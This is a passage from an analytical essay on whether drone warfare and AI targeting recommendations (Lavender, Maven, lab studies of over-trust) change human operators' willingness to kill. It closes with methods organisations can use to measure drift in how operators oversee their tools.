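Otto and Webber found no significant difference in mental health problems between drone pilots and conventional pilots after adjusting for past mental health problems, deployments, age and length of service. Before adjustment, drone pilots had about 60% more problems. But 27% of them already had a mental health problem on record when the comparison began, compared with 16% of conventional pilots, and they had also deployed more often.

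The study doesn't show that killing by remote control is as hard on people as flying over a war zone. Only 82 of the 709 drone pilots had never deployed, and most had flown crewed aircraft in a war before moving to drones. The study therefore mostly compared conventional pilots with former conventional pilots, which could hide a real difference. Only three drone pilots had a new diagnosis of PTSD, so their true risk could be anywhere from a fifth of the conventional pilots' risk to more than twice that risk.

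Pilots in both groups also had good reason to avoid doctors. The Air Force grounds pilots who receive a mental health diagnosis, typically for six months to a year, and they can lose flight pay and chances of promotion.

Anonymous surveys reduce this problem. For *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms*, Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 members of Air Force drone crews, about three quarters of whom had no combat experience before they joined. Forty-seven (4.3%) reported symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD, whereas under 1% of the drone pilots in Otto and Webber's records had a diagnosis. The survey also covered sensor operators and intelligence staff, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that some people keep their symptoms from doctors. Even so, 4.3% is at the low end of the 4% to 18% range found among troops returning from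 the battlefield.

Only 49% of crew members answered the survey, and about 1,130 didn't. The true rate of PTSD symptoms would be about 2% if none of those 1,130 had them, and about 7% if one in ten did. People in distress may have been more eager than others to answer, or more afraid to.

Army drone operators were diagnosed with PTSD less often than other enlisted soldiers. Nelson and colleagues compared 2,856 enlisted drone operators with the rest of the enlisted Army from 2012 to 2014. By the end of the period, 3.26% of the operators had been diagnosed with PTSD, compared with 6.87% of the other soldiers. After adjusting for age, time since combat and other factors, the study found that the operators' risk of a diagnosis was 34% lower. The operators were also 35% less likely to have taken a screening questionnaire for PTSD, but those who took it scored about the same as other soldiers.

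If Alston's fear is correct, the rate should be low, but the operators' relative safety would also make it low. Many of them may also never have killed anyone, because the Army uses its drones mostly for reconnaissance, although one type carries missiles.

A later review, *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, is grimmer, reporting that drone operators have about as much PTSD as some combat troops, and sometimes more. But its figures need checking against the original studies. It says Nelson and colleagues found a rate of 8.2% within 24 months, but their paper gives 3.26%.

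### Shift work and long watches

Part of the strain on crews probably has little to do with killing. In the survey by Chappelle and colleagues, 32% of respondents reported trouble sleeping, the most common symptom. Drones fly around the clock, and nearly two thirds of respondents changed shifts every 30 or 60 days. Chappelle and colleagues think these schedules, rather than what crews see on screen, may explain much of the sleeplessness and irritability.

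People who worked more than 50 hours a week were about 2.4 times as likely to meet the criteria for PTSD as those who worked less, and people who had been in the post more than two years were about 2.6 times as likely as newer arrivals. Both links weakened and were no longer statistically significant when the researchers accounted for shift schedules, age, rank and other factors.

The questionnaire counts emotional numbness as a symptom, so a high score can come from someone distressed by killing or from someone who has stopped feeling much at all. About 8% of all respondents, and 62% of those who met the criteria for PTSD, said they felt numb or unable to have loving feelings for people close to them. The crews who had served longest could therefore have more symptoms even if they had gradually stopped caring about the people they killed.

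Full-time crew members spend 30 to 50 hours a week watching live images of war. WRVO (2011) reported that they often watch the same piece of ground for days, sometimes months, and see people with their families before receiving an order to shoot. The pilot of a fast jet is much nearer to the target but usually sees far less of the person's life. Even if a screen acts as a moral buffer, it also makes the victim familiar. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, a study of Israeli drone operators, describes the experience as both detached and stressful.

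### Does guilt show that restraint has survived?

Moral injury is lasting distress at having done or witnessed something one believes is wrong. It can overlap with PTSD, but a person can develop PTSD from an experience they feel no guilt about.

*Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) provides the best evidence of guilt in these surveys. It covered 715 Air Force crew members who had watched at least one traumatic event in real time, 6.15% of whom met the criteria for PTSD. Crew members who more often felt they shared responsibility for injuring or killing bystanders were more likely to meet the criteria, whether or not they had expected the risk to bystanders.

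People who had stopped caring about bystanders would be unlikely to fall ill over their deaths, so this suggests that at least some crew members still cared. But symptoms also rose with the number of times crew members had watched enemy forces kill civilians, which wasn't the crews' fault, so horror may account for part of the effect. People who are already unwell may also blame themselves more.

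Interviews give more detail about how crews think. Peter Lee, a former air force chaplain, interviewed British crews for *Reaper Force* (2018). Joseph Chapa, an American officer and philosopher who had flown Predator drones, interviewed American crews for *Is Remote Warfare Moral?* (2022). Both books describe people who took killing seriously and came to know their targets' daily lives, and Chapa argues that crews still have to use moral judgment at a distance. These accounts make it hard to believe that everyone who kills through a screen treats it as a game. They are weaker evidence of how common indifference is, because crew members who no longer care have little reason to volunteer for an interview and might not admit their indifference to a former chaplain.

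Even sincere guilt doesn't show that someone still has moral restraint, because restraint means holding back. A sensor operator could feel terrible after every strike and still guide the next missile to its target. The guilt would show that the operator still had moral standards, but those standards might no longer affect what the operator did. Crews also act under orders, so an operator who had doubts may have had little say in whether to strike.

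A lack of distress is even harder to interpret. About 94% of the crew members in the 2019 survey did not meet the criteria for PTSD. Many of them may have grieved without becoming ill, some may have hidden their symptoms, and others may have believed that the strikes were right. An essay in The Psychologist recounts that the Obama administration justified drone strikes as self-defense, and an operator who accepted that argument from the start could feel no distress without having changed. Only people who used to mind such killings and no longer do would show value drift, and a single survey can't identify them.

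### Does distance make killing easier?

In 2017, the psychologist Abraham Rutchick and colleagues used ladybugs, which most people like, to test how distance affects killing. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes how 317 students each received ten ladybugs in clear capsules and a machine that appeared to grind them up. The researchers asked them to kill at least two, supposedly to test the machine, and let them kill up to ten. The machine was fake, and no ladybugs died. Some students sat two feet from the machine, while others operated it remotely and could see and hear it over a video link.

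Students in the same room as the machine killed fewer ladybugs than those who operated it remotely. Whether the remote students thought the machine was nearby or across the country made no significant difference.

The remote students killed more ladybugs than the students beside the machine, even though they could see and hear it, which is a reason to doubt that good cameras can make up for distance. But they watched ladybugs in capsules for a few minutes, whereas a drone crew may watch a family for weeks. The students beside the machine may also have held back out of squeamishness rather than conscience, and some of the remote students may have doubted that the ladybugs were real.

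War differs from the experiment in ways that could make the effect of distance larger or smaller. Soldiers have orders, rules about whom they may shoot and an enemy who may kill their comrades, and a person's death matters far more to most people than an insect's. The experiment supports the idea that operating a machine remotely can weaken restraint, but it can't show how much more readily a drone crew would fire than a soldier on the ground.

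The study also can't show whether using the machine remotely changed students' values, because the remote students never went on to use it in person. According to CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017), students who killed more reported fewer negative emotions. Killing may have dulled their feelings, or they may have killed more because it bothered them less to begin with.

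Repeated killing may influence values more than distance does. Jarrett (2012), in *How killing begets more killing (of bugs)*, describes an experiment by Andy Martens and Spee Kosloff in which participants became more willing to kill bugs after they had already killed some. The participants thought they were learning about exterminators' work. The result is closer to what Alston feared, but a short laboratory task can't show whether the change would last.

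Former drone crews may also misremember how they felt about their first strikes, even if they answer honestly. *Recall of an Insect-Killing Experience* (Choi, Mcmanus and colleagues, 2017) found that people's memories of an insect-killing task were biased and that their negative feelings lingered.

### Ukraine's points for hits

*Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) describes how Ukraine rewards its drone units for successful strikes. Troops upload video of a strike to DELTA, the software Ukraine's forces use to share battlefield information. Specialists at Brave1, a government program for defense technology, check the video. The unit then earns points, which it can spend on drones and other equipment in an online marketplace.

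Ukrinform reported in *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026) that National Guard units had saved more than 1.7 million points by November 2026, worth $195 million, or about $115 a point. A unit's members can't take the points home as pay, but better equipment can keep them alive, so the scheme gives them a strong reason to collect points.

*Бойцы ВСУ за еБали заказали уже полмиллиона дронов* (Chernenko, 2026) reports that a strike can count as a hit even if it doesn't destroy the target, and that units can earn points for actions other than killing Russian soldiers. Officials also use the points to show units their priorities. In December 2026, Bondarenko reported in *В пять раз больше мотивации* ("Five times more motivation") that small air defense units would earn five times as many points for downing a jet-powered attack drone as for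 an ordinary one. Shooting down an unmanned drone raises few moral questions, so a unit could chase these points without becoming less restrained.

Rewarding hits is more dangerous when a crew isn't sure whether the people on its screen are soldiers. In the threshold model, the reward raises the gain from being right, so the crew needs less certainty before it fires. This alone wouldn't change the crew's values, but after years of counting hits, the crew might come to care about the count itself. Virginia's judges mostly kept their own priorities after the state gave them risk scores, but they weren't given equipment for following the scores, as drone crews are for hits.

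A crew paid only for hits earns nothing for letting a doubtful target go. The people who check the videos may notice an unlawful strike, and a record of every hit could help commanders enforce the rules. But confirming that a drone reached its target doesn't establish that the crew was right to choose it.

Ukraine recorded about 105,800 drone hits in January 2026 and 257,264 in October, according to Averre. More drones, more crews or better equipment could also explain this increase, so it isn't evidence that crews have become more willing to kill. No published study seems to have measured how the scheme affects crews' values. Ukrainian crews are also defending their own country, often from near the front, so even a good study of them might not apply to crews who work out of danger on another continent.

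### Who joins, who stays and what stays secret

Air forces choose drone crews carefully, so the results are hard to apply to other people. American pilots have to pass psychological and background checks. Colonel Kent McDonald, who worked on an early study of drone crews, told WRVO that the Air Force looks for "family people" with "good values". Even if such people keep their restraint after years of remote killing, less carefully chosen operators might not.

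Departures can also make crew members seem to have changed when they haven't. Suppose 20 of 100 new crew members are deeply troubled by killing. If half of those 20 leave within two years, but only a tenth of the other 80 do, 10 of the remaining 82 are deeply troubled. That share has fallen from 20% to about 12%, which researchers comparing surveys of the crew could mistake for growing indifference.

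To rule this out, researchers would have to follow the same people from before their first mission until after they left. Chappelle and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measurements from before their participants joined drone crews. They also didn't ask which traumatic events people had experienced, so they couldn't compare those who had killed with those who had only watched.

The most useful evidence about restraint may be in classified mission records, which could show how often crews question an order, ask for more time or refuse to fire. Outside researchers can't normally see these records, and even with access they might not be able to tell why a pilot's behavior changed. A pilot who asked for a second look before most strikes in the first year and before hardly any in the fifth might have become more skilled, more careless or more willing to kill bystanders. Researchers could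 better distinguish these explanations if the pilot judged written cases with stated probabilities, like those for the police sergeant, before the first mission and again after the last.

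## What happens when AI recommends whom to attack?

Drone crews usually get their targets from other people, who have studied a place or person and concluded that an attack is lawful. AI systems now do part of that work by picking out possible targets from video, phone data and intelligence reports, which an officer then accepts or rejects. If officers accept more suggestions than before, they may have come to care less about the people on the screen. As with the police sergeant's signature, it is also possible that their beliefs about the facts have changed, they have lost a skill, their situation has changed, or different officers now hold the job.

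### A robot that guessed

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily advice can overturn such a decision. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for about two thirds of a second each. Each photograph had a symbol marking either enemy fighters or civilians. Participants then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong, but it actually agreed or disagreed at random.

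To make people take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of children and of the wreckage left by a drone strike. They also told participants that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so nobody could protect civilians by never firing.

| Result | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 American adults, online |
|---|---|---|
| First answer was correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
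| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answer was correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

UC Merced's *Study* (2024), the university's summary for the public, describes this as a fall in accuracy from about 70% to about 50%. That applies only to the half of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. In the other half, people kept nearly all of their first answers. Over all the rounds, the random advice must still have lowered accuracy considerably, to roughly 63% among the students and 53% among the online participants.

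Participants' beliefs explain most of this. The online group rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Those who changed their answers had been only about 50% confident in them, and someone who is half sure should listen to a more capable partner. The robot's behavior also gave them little reason to doubt it. On average, participants were about 55% confident in their first answers. If they took that as their accuracy, they would expect even a perfect robot to disagree with them 45% of the time, and this one disagreed 50% of the time. They never learned which answers were right, so they had little chance of discovering that its advice was worthless.

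There is also some evidence that participants kept their restraint. They changed their minds less often when they had first identified the people as civilians than when they had identified them as enemies, so the robot was less likely to talk them into an attack than out of one.

Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were not soldiers and that their task looks nothing like real military targeting, in which officers have more sources of information, colleagues to consult and rules to follow. Training might make an officer more sceptical of a machine, or more used to acting on information that somebody else has supplied. But the robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants changed 68% of their answers when a humanoid robot disagreed and 65% when a boxlike machine disagreed in a line of text, which is closer to what an officer would see.

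### When officers can look for themselves

Future officers with a better view took much less notice of AI. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, 54 in a first round and 27 in a second. Each trainee played a gunner in a shelter, protecting colleagues 500 meters away. In each of 12 video clips, a stranger appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, and the trainee decided whether to shoot. Some clips had text labels like those from software that identifies objects, and half of the labels were wrong.

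The labels had no significant effect on whether trainees made the right decision. The researchers suspected the first clips were too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred them for the second round. The share of right decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still made no significant difference.

The trainees' own eyes were not a reliable safeguard either. One of the harmless objects was an oddly shaped camera. In the clear clips, the researchers' statistical model put the chance of a right decision at 94% when a person in uniform held a rifle, but at only 32% when the person held the camera. Most trainees would therefore have shot someone who was unarmed, and a correct label would not have saved the victim. (The paper also concludes that the trainees were hesitant to shoot, which is hard to reconcile with this result.)

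Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that some of the ethical worry about such software and some of the hope that it will prevent mistakes are premature. Their second round was too small to settle either point. In the blurred clips with a rifle, the estimated chance of a right decision was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label. With 27 people, even a gap that large could be due to chance. The clips were also slow, at about 20 seconds each, and many trainees stopped trusting the labels after seeing the first mistake.

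Holbrook's robot was wrong just as often, but people couldn't spot its mistakes because the evidence was no longer on the screen. People seem to defer most when they can't check. Many wartime recommendations resemble Holbrook's task more than the Australian one. A gunner can look again at what a stranger is holding, but an officer who receives a name and a score can't tell by looking whether the person belongs to an armed group.

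### Feeling less responsible

A recommendation may also make officers feel less responsible for their decisions. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), military cadets acted as drone operators without AI, with an AI system that tended to recommend attacking, and with one that tended to recommend holding back. When an attack risked killing the wrong people, the systems' advice influenced the cadets' decisions. The cadets also felt less responsible for their decisions with either system than without AI.

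An earlier pilot study by the same team shows how such a task works. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy looked at a grid showing allied soldiers and sometimes an enemy. If the cadets left the enemy alone, five allies would die. Attacking would kill the enemy, but might also kill allies nearby. If 20 allies each had a 20% chance of dying, an attack would kill four of them on average, so the software recommended it. At 30%, it would kill six on average, so the software recommended holding fire.

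The cadets did the task with only basic help in seeing distances, then with a scale showing the risk to allies or a yes-or-no recommendation. How often they attacked did not change significantly. But on a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating of their own responsibility fell from 84 with basic help to 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation.

This looks like the moral buffer that Cummings warned about, but feeling less responsible did not make these cadets more willing to attack. Their lower ratings may accurately describe a decision that the AI helped to make. In the published experiment, cadets also felt less responsible when they used the cautious system, so wanting an excuse to kill can't fully explain the drop.

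Two studies found that time pressure did not make people rely more on AI. In *Split-Second Decisions*, which gave cadets and officers some obviously wrong advice, AI support made participants more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, but time pressure did not increase this effect. Shaw and Nave's puzzle solvers didn't consult their chatbot more when they had to hurry, either. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers had either 15 seconds or 4 seconds to decide. They rated their responsibility at 75 without AI and 69 with it, and slightly lower when they had to hurry. However, a few seconds of time pressure in a laboratory is weak evidence of how people would use AI during weeks of long shifts in a war.

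### Three months with a robot adviser

All of these experiments were short, but in *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) gave 62 American military cadets an assistant for three months of simulated command exercises. The assistant, a robot for 41 cadets and a human for 21, gathered intelligence and checked targets. Afterwards, the cadets chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Sacrificing every soldier to save all the civilians would kill six million people, and sacrificing every civilian to save all the soldiers would kill four million.

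The cadets first chose alone. Their assistant then advised them to minimize total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and 30 of the 62 changed their choice. The robot and the human assistant were about equally persuasive, with 49% and 48% of cadets changing their choice. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians even if more people died overall. Of the 30 who had changed their choice, 28 changed it again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original choice.

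The cadets knew how many people would die under each option, so a change of mind reflects how they weighed soldiers against civilians, not what they believed about the facts. That makes the study better evidence about values than Holbrook's. But a preference that reverses after one more message is not value drift. The study also can't show how three months with an assistant affected the cadets, because nobody measured their judgments beforehand and every group had one. Cadets who had worked with a robot did make much the same first choices as those who had worked with a human.

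### Lavender

The best-known wartime case is Lavender, a system the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza after Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group and marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. A sample check had found it right about 90% of the time. Officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mostly to confirm that the target was male.

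The officers also said that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed them to kill up to 15 or 20 civilian bystanders for each junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. In earlier conflicts, the army had not accepted any civilian deaths in attacks on junior militants.

The army denied much of this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that commanders weighed the expected harm to civilians before each strike.

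If the officers' account is accurate, human review can't have added much. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks. If 10% of the names were wrong, 3,700 people would be on the list by mistake, and checking that they were men would remove few of them.

But the reported limit on civilian deaths could do far more harm than the software's mistakes. In 100 attacks on people whom Lavender had marked, about 10 would target the wrong person. The limit would permit up to 1,500 or 2,000 bystander deaths in the same attacks. The actual toll could be much lower, because many strikes would not have come near the limit. Still, an army could kill a great many civilians under this limit even if its software made no mistakes. Under the old limit, it would have had to call off many of the attacks, even with flawed software.

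Commanders set that limit, so an officer who worked within it was following a changed rule. The 20-second review also seems like a response to orders and workload. Officers may also have believed the list, since those who knew about the sample check had some reason to trust it. Whether it was reasonable to act on a list with that many errors is a separate question. An officer might have known the error rate, thought it too high and approved the names anyway because superiors wanted more targets.

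One officer's account hints at a change in restraint. The officer told the Guardian that everyone there had lost people on October 7, then said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." This fits the idea of a moral buffer well, but grief and anger could have weakened the officers' restraint without any software. To separate the effect of AI from that of grief and anger, a researcher would have to compare these officers with others who had suffered similar losses and worked under the same limits but chose targets by hand.

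### How Maven speeds up an attack

More is public about how the United States' targeting software works. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video for objects, because its drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. The project led to the Maven Smart System, built mainly by the data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, about ten times what they could have managed without it.

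Maven saves time at each step. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one map, and draws a yellow box around anything its image recognition software identifies as a possible target. A user can click on the box to see a list of nearby aircraft and weapons, ranked by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the attack and watch the result in the same program. Staff used to copy this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, have since made Maven even faster by answering questions in plain English and finding patterns in thousands of detections.

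In an exercise series in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS argues that Maven speeds up decisions without making them less rigorous, because people still check the software's labels. This argument has some merit, since analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analyzing it, according to Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven. If software collects the data, analysts could think harder about each target.

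They could also use the time to attack more targets. According to GZERO Media (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. Suppose 20 people each work a 12-hour shift, for a total of 14,400 minutes a day. They could spend 144 minutes of staff time on each of 100 targets, about 14 minutes on each of 1,000, or less than 3 minutes on each of 5,000. A real team of 20 may not handle that many, but adding targets can quickly use up the time that the software saves. CSIS's evidence covers speed and staffing, not how often people using Maven choose the wrong target.

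### "Accept, accept, accept"

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, has described an army artillery targeter who doubted the system at first but later changed his mind. GZERO Media reports that he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared on his screen, with little idea why the machine had flagged them.

The same person was involved before and after, so a change of staff can't explain the difference. He may have learned that Maven was usually right and acted on that better-informed belief. He may also have fallen into automation bias, especially if he accepted suggestions that he would have questioned from a colleague. Or the targets may simply have come too fast for him to examine. Nothing in his story suggests that he minded killing the wrong person any less. Accepting a possible target is an early step, and the military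 says that a commander makes the final decision. But a mistake can get past both the targeter and the commander if each relies on the other to check.

Other soldiers' doubts had been well founded. According to a Lawfare review of Manson's book, special operations troops found an early version of Maven useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes detect people and vehicles. During one live raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. Yet more than half of its detections were still wrong. Troops who kept using it as a source of tips to check had changed their view of the software for a good reason and kept their own judgment.

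The targeter's habit is more worrying because a fast system gives its users fewer chances to learn when it fails. In *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says the American commander in the region described AI as cutting some processes from days or hours to seconds. Manson wants the public to know whether people in that position would doubt the machine or themselves first. Holbrook's participants mostly doubted themselves, though they had no experience of the robot's mistakes.

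### The school in Minab

In February 2026, a strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reports differ on how many people died. Bloomberg points to outdated data, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI as causes. Other sources blame human error alone.

The two accounts overlap more than they may seem to. If a database still listed a building under an old use, someone had made the error of not correcting it. Software that draws on the database would then repeat the mistake, and an officer who trusted the software might not look for a newer picture. Staff cuts could have removed the person who would have noticed. Whether someone blames people or the way they used AI depends on whether they stress the first step or the later ones.

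Most of the explanations for changed behavior could fit some part of this attack. Outdated data can create a mistaken belief, and staff cuts change the situation people work in. The cuts might also have left less experienced people in the job, so that the organisation lost a skill even though no individual did. Reliance on AI suggests automation bias. Neither account describes an officer who knew the building was a school and attacked it anyway, so neither is evidence of value drift. An officer could have come to think that mistakes mattered less and that targets therefore needed less checking, but that would be hard to see from outside.

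The official inquiry is still unpublished, so it has not been publicly established whether software proposed the school as a target or only passed on an old record, who checked that record, or how long they had. It is also unclear whether a full staff working at the pace of earlier wars would have found the mistake.

A faster pace of strikes alone can increase the number of disasters. Suppose one target record in 1,000 is dangerously out of date and nobody catches it. A force that strikes 100 targets a day will hit such a target about once every ten days, while a force that strikes 1,000 will hit about one a day. The second force causes ten times as much harm even if its officers are just as careful and have the same values. If the faster pace also leaves less time for checking, the error rate will rise.

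### A false report about a Chinese ship

AI can also mislead people who never use it. A false report prepared with AI assistance nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Boarding another country's ship by mistake could start a serious confrontation, especially with China.

A mistaken belief is enough to explain this incident. The forces preparing to board might have responded the same way years earlier to a true report. The confidence they required before acting could have been as high as ever, because a false report can make someone confident enough to meet any requirement short of certainty.

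In this case, the person who acts is further removed from the AI. Maven's users at least know that software drew the yellow box. A commander who reads a finished report may not know which parts came from a language model, and so can't decide how much to discount them. Automation bias in one office may then have consequences in another. Training the commander to be sceptical of AI would help only if the report made clear where AI had contributed.

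### Changed rules and changed people

In Gaza, the officers reported new limits on civilian deaths. In Iran, American forces struck targets at a new pace. Either change could lead to more deaths even if every officer's values stayed the same. *Tools of war and virtue* argues that because war is a collective undertaking, the loss of ethical skill in armed forces is a problem for institutions as well as individuals. Actions that are acceptable one at a time may also become wrong on a larger scale, and a single operator may not see enough to notice. For example, ten officers could each approve a defensible strike on a different road and together cut off a hospital.

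People who say they would accept more risk may be responding to different circumstances rather than changing their values. Manson told Bateman that military planners expect to accept more risk from imperfect AI in a war at sea in the Pacific than in a city. They said civilian ships would have had time to leave, so almost everything in the area would belong to the enemy.

The threshold model shows why this need not involve different values. Suppose image recognition software flags 90% of enemy objects and, by mistake, 10% of harmless ones. If 95 of every 100 ships in a stretch of sea are hostile, it will flag about 86 ships, more than 99% of them hostile. If only 20 of every 100 vehicles in a city are hostile, it will flag 18 hostile vehicles and 8 harmless ones, so only 69% of those flagged will be hostile. A commander who insists on being 90% sure would accept the software's suggestions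 at sea and reject them in the city. The danger is that the commander may keep accepting its suggestions after the war moves ashore or civilian ships return.

New rules can still change people's values over time. An officer might at first approve a strike that may kill 15 civilians only because the rules allow it, but after approving many such strikes, come to see 15 as a reasonable number. While the rule is in force, this officer and one who still hates it will approve the same strikes. If the army then restored the old limit, the officer whose values hadn't changed would be relieved, while the other might resent the limit as needless caution and look for ways around it.

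Moving the artillery targeter to a unit without Maven would be a similar test. If he went back to questioning what he saw, his habit of clicking "accept" would have come from the tool and its pace. No published study seems to have followed officers who moved from AI-assisted targeting to work without AI.

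## How could an organisation tell that its operators are changing?

An organisation can follow its own staff more easily than outside researchers can. It may already log how often they override their software, but a fall in that number is hard to interpret.

Suppose a group of sergeants signs warrants based on face recognition matches. The software gives them 1,000 matches a year, of which 100 are wrong, and they catch and override 80 of those. The next year they override only 40. The software may have improved and made only 50 mistakes, and the sergeants again caught 80% of them. Or it may have made 100 mistakes as before, but the sergeants noticed only 40. Or they may have doubted 80 of the 100 wrong matches, as before, but signed warrants for half of those anyway because they had come to care less about wrongful arrests. The log records 40 overrides in all three cases, but 10 bad warrants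 get through if the software improved and 60 if the sergeants changed.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing operators' override rate with the machine's measured error rate. This would show whether the software had improved and identify any operator who never overrides a machine that makes mistakes. Because a high override rate doesn't prove that oversight is good, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends also reviewing individual cases.

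An overall approval rate can hide changes in how operators decide. In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving risk scores to the staff who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff investigated 63% of reports before the scores were introduced and 57% afterwards, a small change in an office with limited capacity to investigate. But the rate rose from 65% to 77% among the highest-risk reports and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest.

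Asking staff whether they still check carefully doesn't help much. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing hidden defects.

### Four measurements

The organisation should test its staff before the tool arrives, or it won't know whether a lax operator was always lax. It can't wait until people have settled in. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, some of the groups that saw AI recommendations lowered their standard of evidence within a single session, which typically took 35 minutes. People who knew more about the task were just as susceptible, so the organisation should test its experts too.

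A baseline for each person also helps show whether an overall shift comes from people changing or from some of them leaving, as could happen in drone crews. Fogliato and colleagues checked for this by looking only at staff who had handled at least 500 reports both before and after the scores arrived, and found the same shift toward high-risk cases. But the people who changed most may be among those who quit, and following only those who stay would miss them. The organisation should therefore test people when they leave.

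The second measurement uses seeded cases, which have a known right answer and arrive unannounced in an operator's normal work. The organisation decides how many errors to plant and how hard they are, so if operators catch fewer, the reason can't be that a better tool left fewer to catch. To test reliance on software, the organisation has to present each planted error as a result from the software, such as a false face match. The department also has to stop any seeded warrant before it reaches a judge.

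It also helps to track real mistakes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI companies record whether people find each defect in AI-written work during review or only later. This works for defects that eventually crash the software, but a police department may never learn that a suspect it jailed was innocent.

Third, operators should judge written cases that state the probabilities, without using the tool. Any change in their judgments then can't be explained by new beliefs about the evidence, fear of overruling the software or lost skill. Inferring operators' thresholds for acting from their choices is better than asking for them, because Boland and Lehmann cite evidence that doctors' own estimates of their treatment thresholds don't match the ones they apply.

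The available options also have to stay the same. In *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza*, the probability of flu at which doctors sought more information was higher than in an earlier study. This was probably because the doctors were seeing patients remotely and would have had to bring them in, whereas those in the earlier study could order a test. A sergeant's threshold could rise in the same way if asking for a second witness became more trouble.

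Finally, the organisation should give the same tests to similar staff who don't use the tool. If their results change just as much, the cause is probably something that affected everyone, such as a new chief, a heavier workload or growing familiarity with the tests.

### An invented example

Suppose a department's sergeants reject 32 of 40 seeded errors in the first month and 22 of 40 in the sixth, a fall from 80% to 55%. Over both months they rejected 67.5%, so the standard test for comparing two proportions gives

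z = (0.80 − 0.55) / √(0.675 × 0.325 × (1/40 + 1/40)) ≈ 2.4

If nothing had changed, a difference this large would arise less than 2% of the time. The true fall could still be anywhere from about 5 to 45 percentage points. The calculation also treats the 80 decisions as independent, so the department should spread the seeded cases evenly among its sergeants. Otherwise, two careless sergeants could get most of them in one month.

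The department also needs to know how often sergeants reject sound requests. Suppose they rejected 8 of 40 in the first month. Benk and Miller measure the ability to tell two kinds of case apart with

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

Here H is the share of bad requests rejected, F is the share of sound ones rejected, and Z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. In the first month d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.7. If sergeants reject only 3 of the 40 sound requests in the sixth month, d′ is about 1.6. They can still tell sound requests from bad ones almost as well, but they have become more willing to approve requests of either kind. If they reject 18 of the 40, d′ drops to about 0.3, and they are close to guessing.

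The sergeants could still be approving readily because they trust the software, so the department looks at its sessions without the tool. These include ordinary photographs, which test skill, and written cases with a stated figure of 0.85. Sergeants approved 10% of those written cases at the start.

| Unaided photographs in month six | Approvals at a stated 0.85 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
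| As good as before | Still 10% | Deference or inattention when the software is on |
| Worse | Still 10% | Lost skill |
| As good as before | Up to 40% | A lower decision threshold |
| Worse | Up to 40% | Lost skill and a lower threshold |

The sessions should include low probabilities too. If approvals also rise sharply at a stated probability of 0.30, the sergeants have probably stopped reading the cases. A lower threshold counts as value drift only if it lasts, so the department would have to repeat the sessions after some weeks without the software.

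### Fake threats in airport luggage

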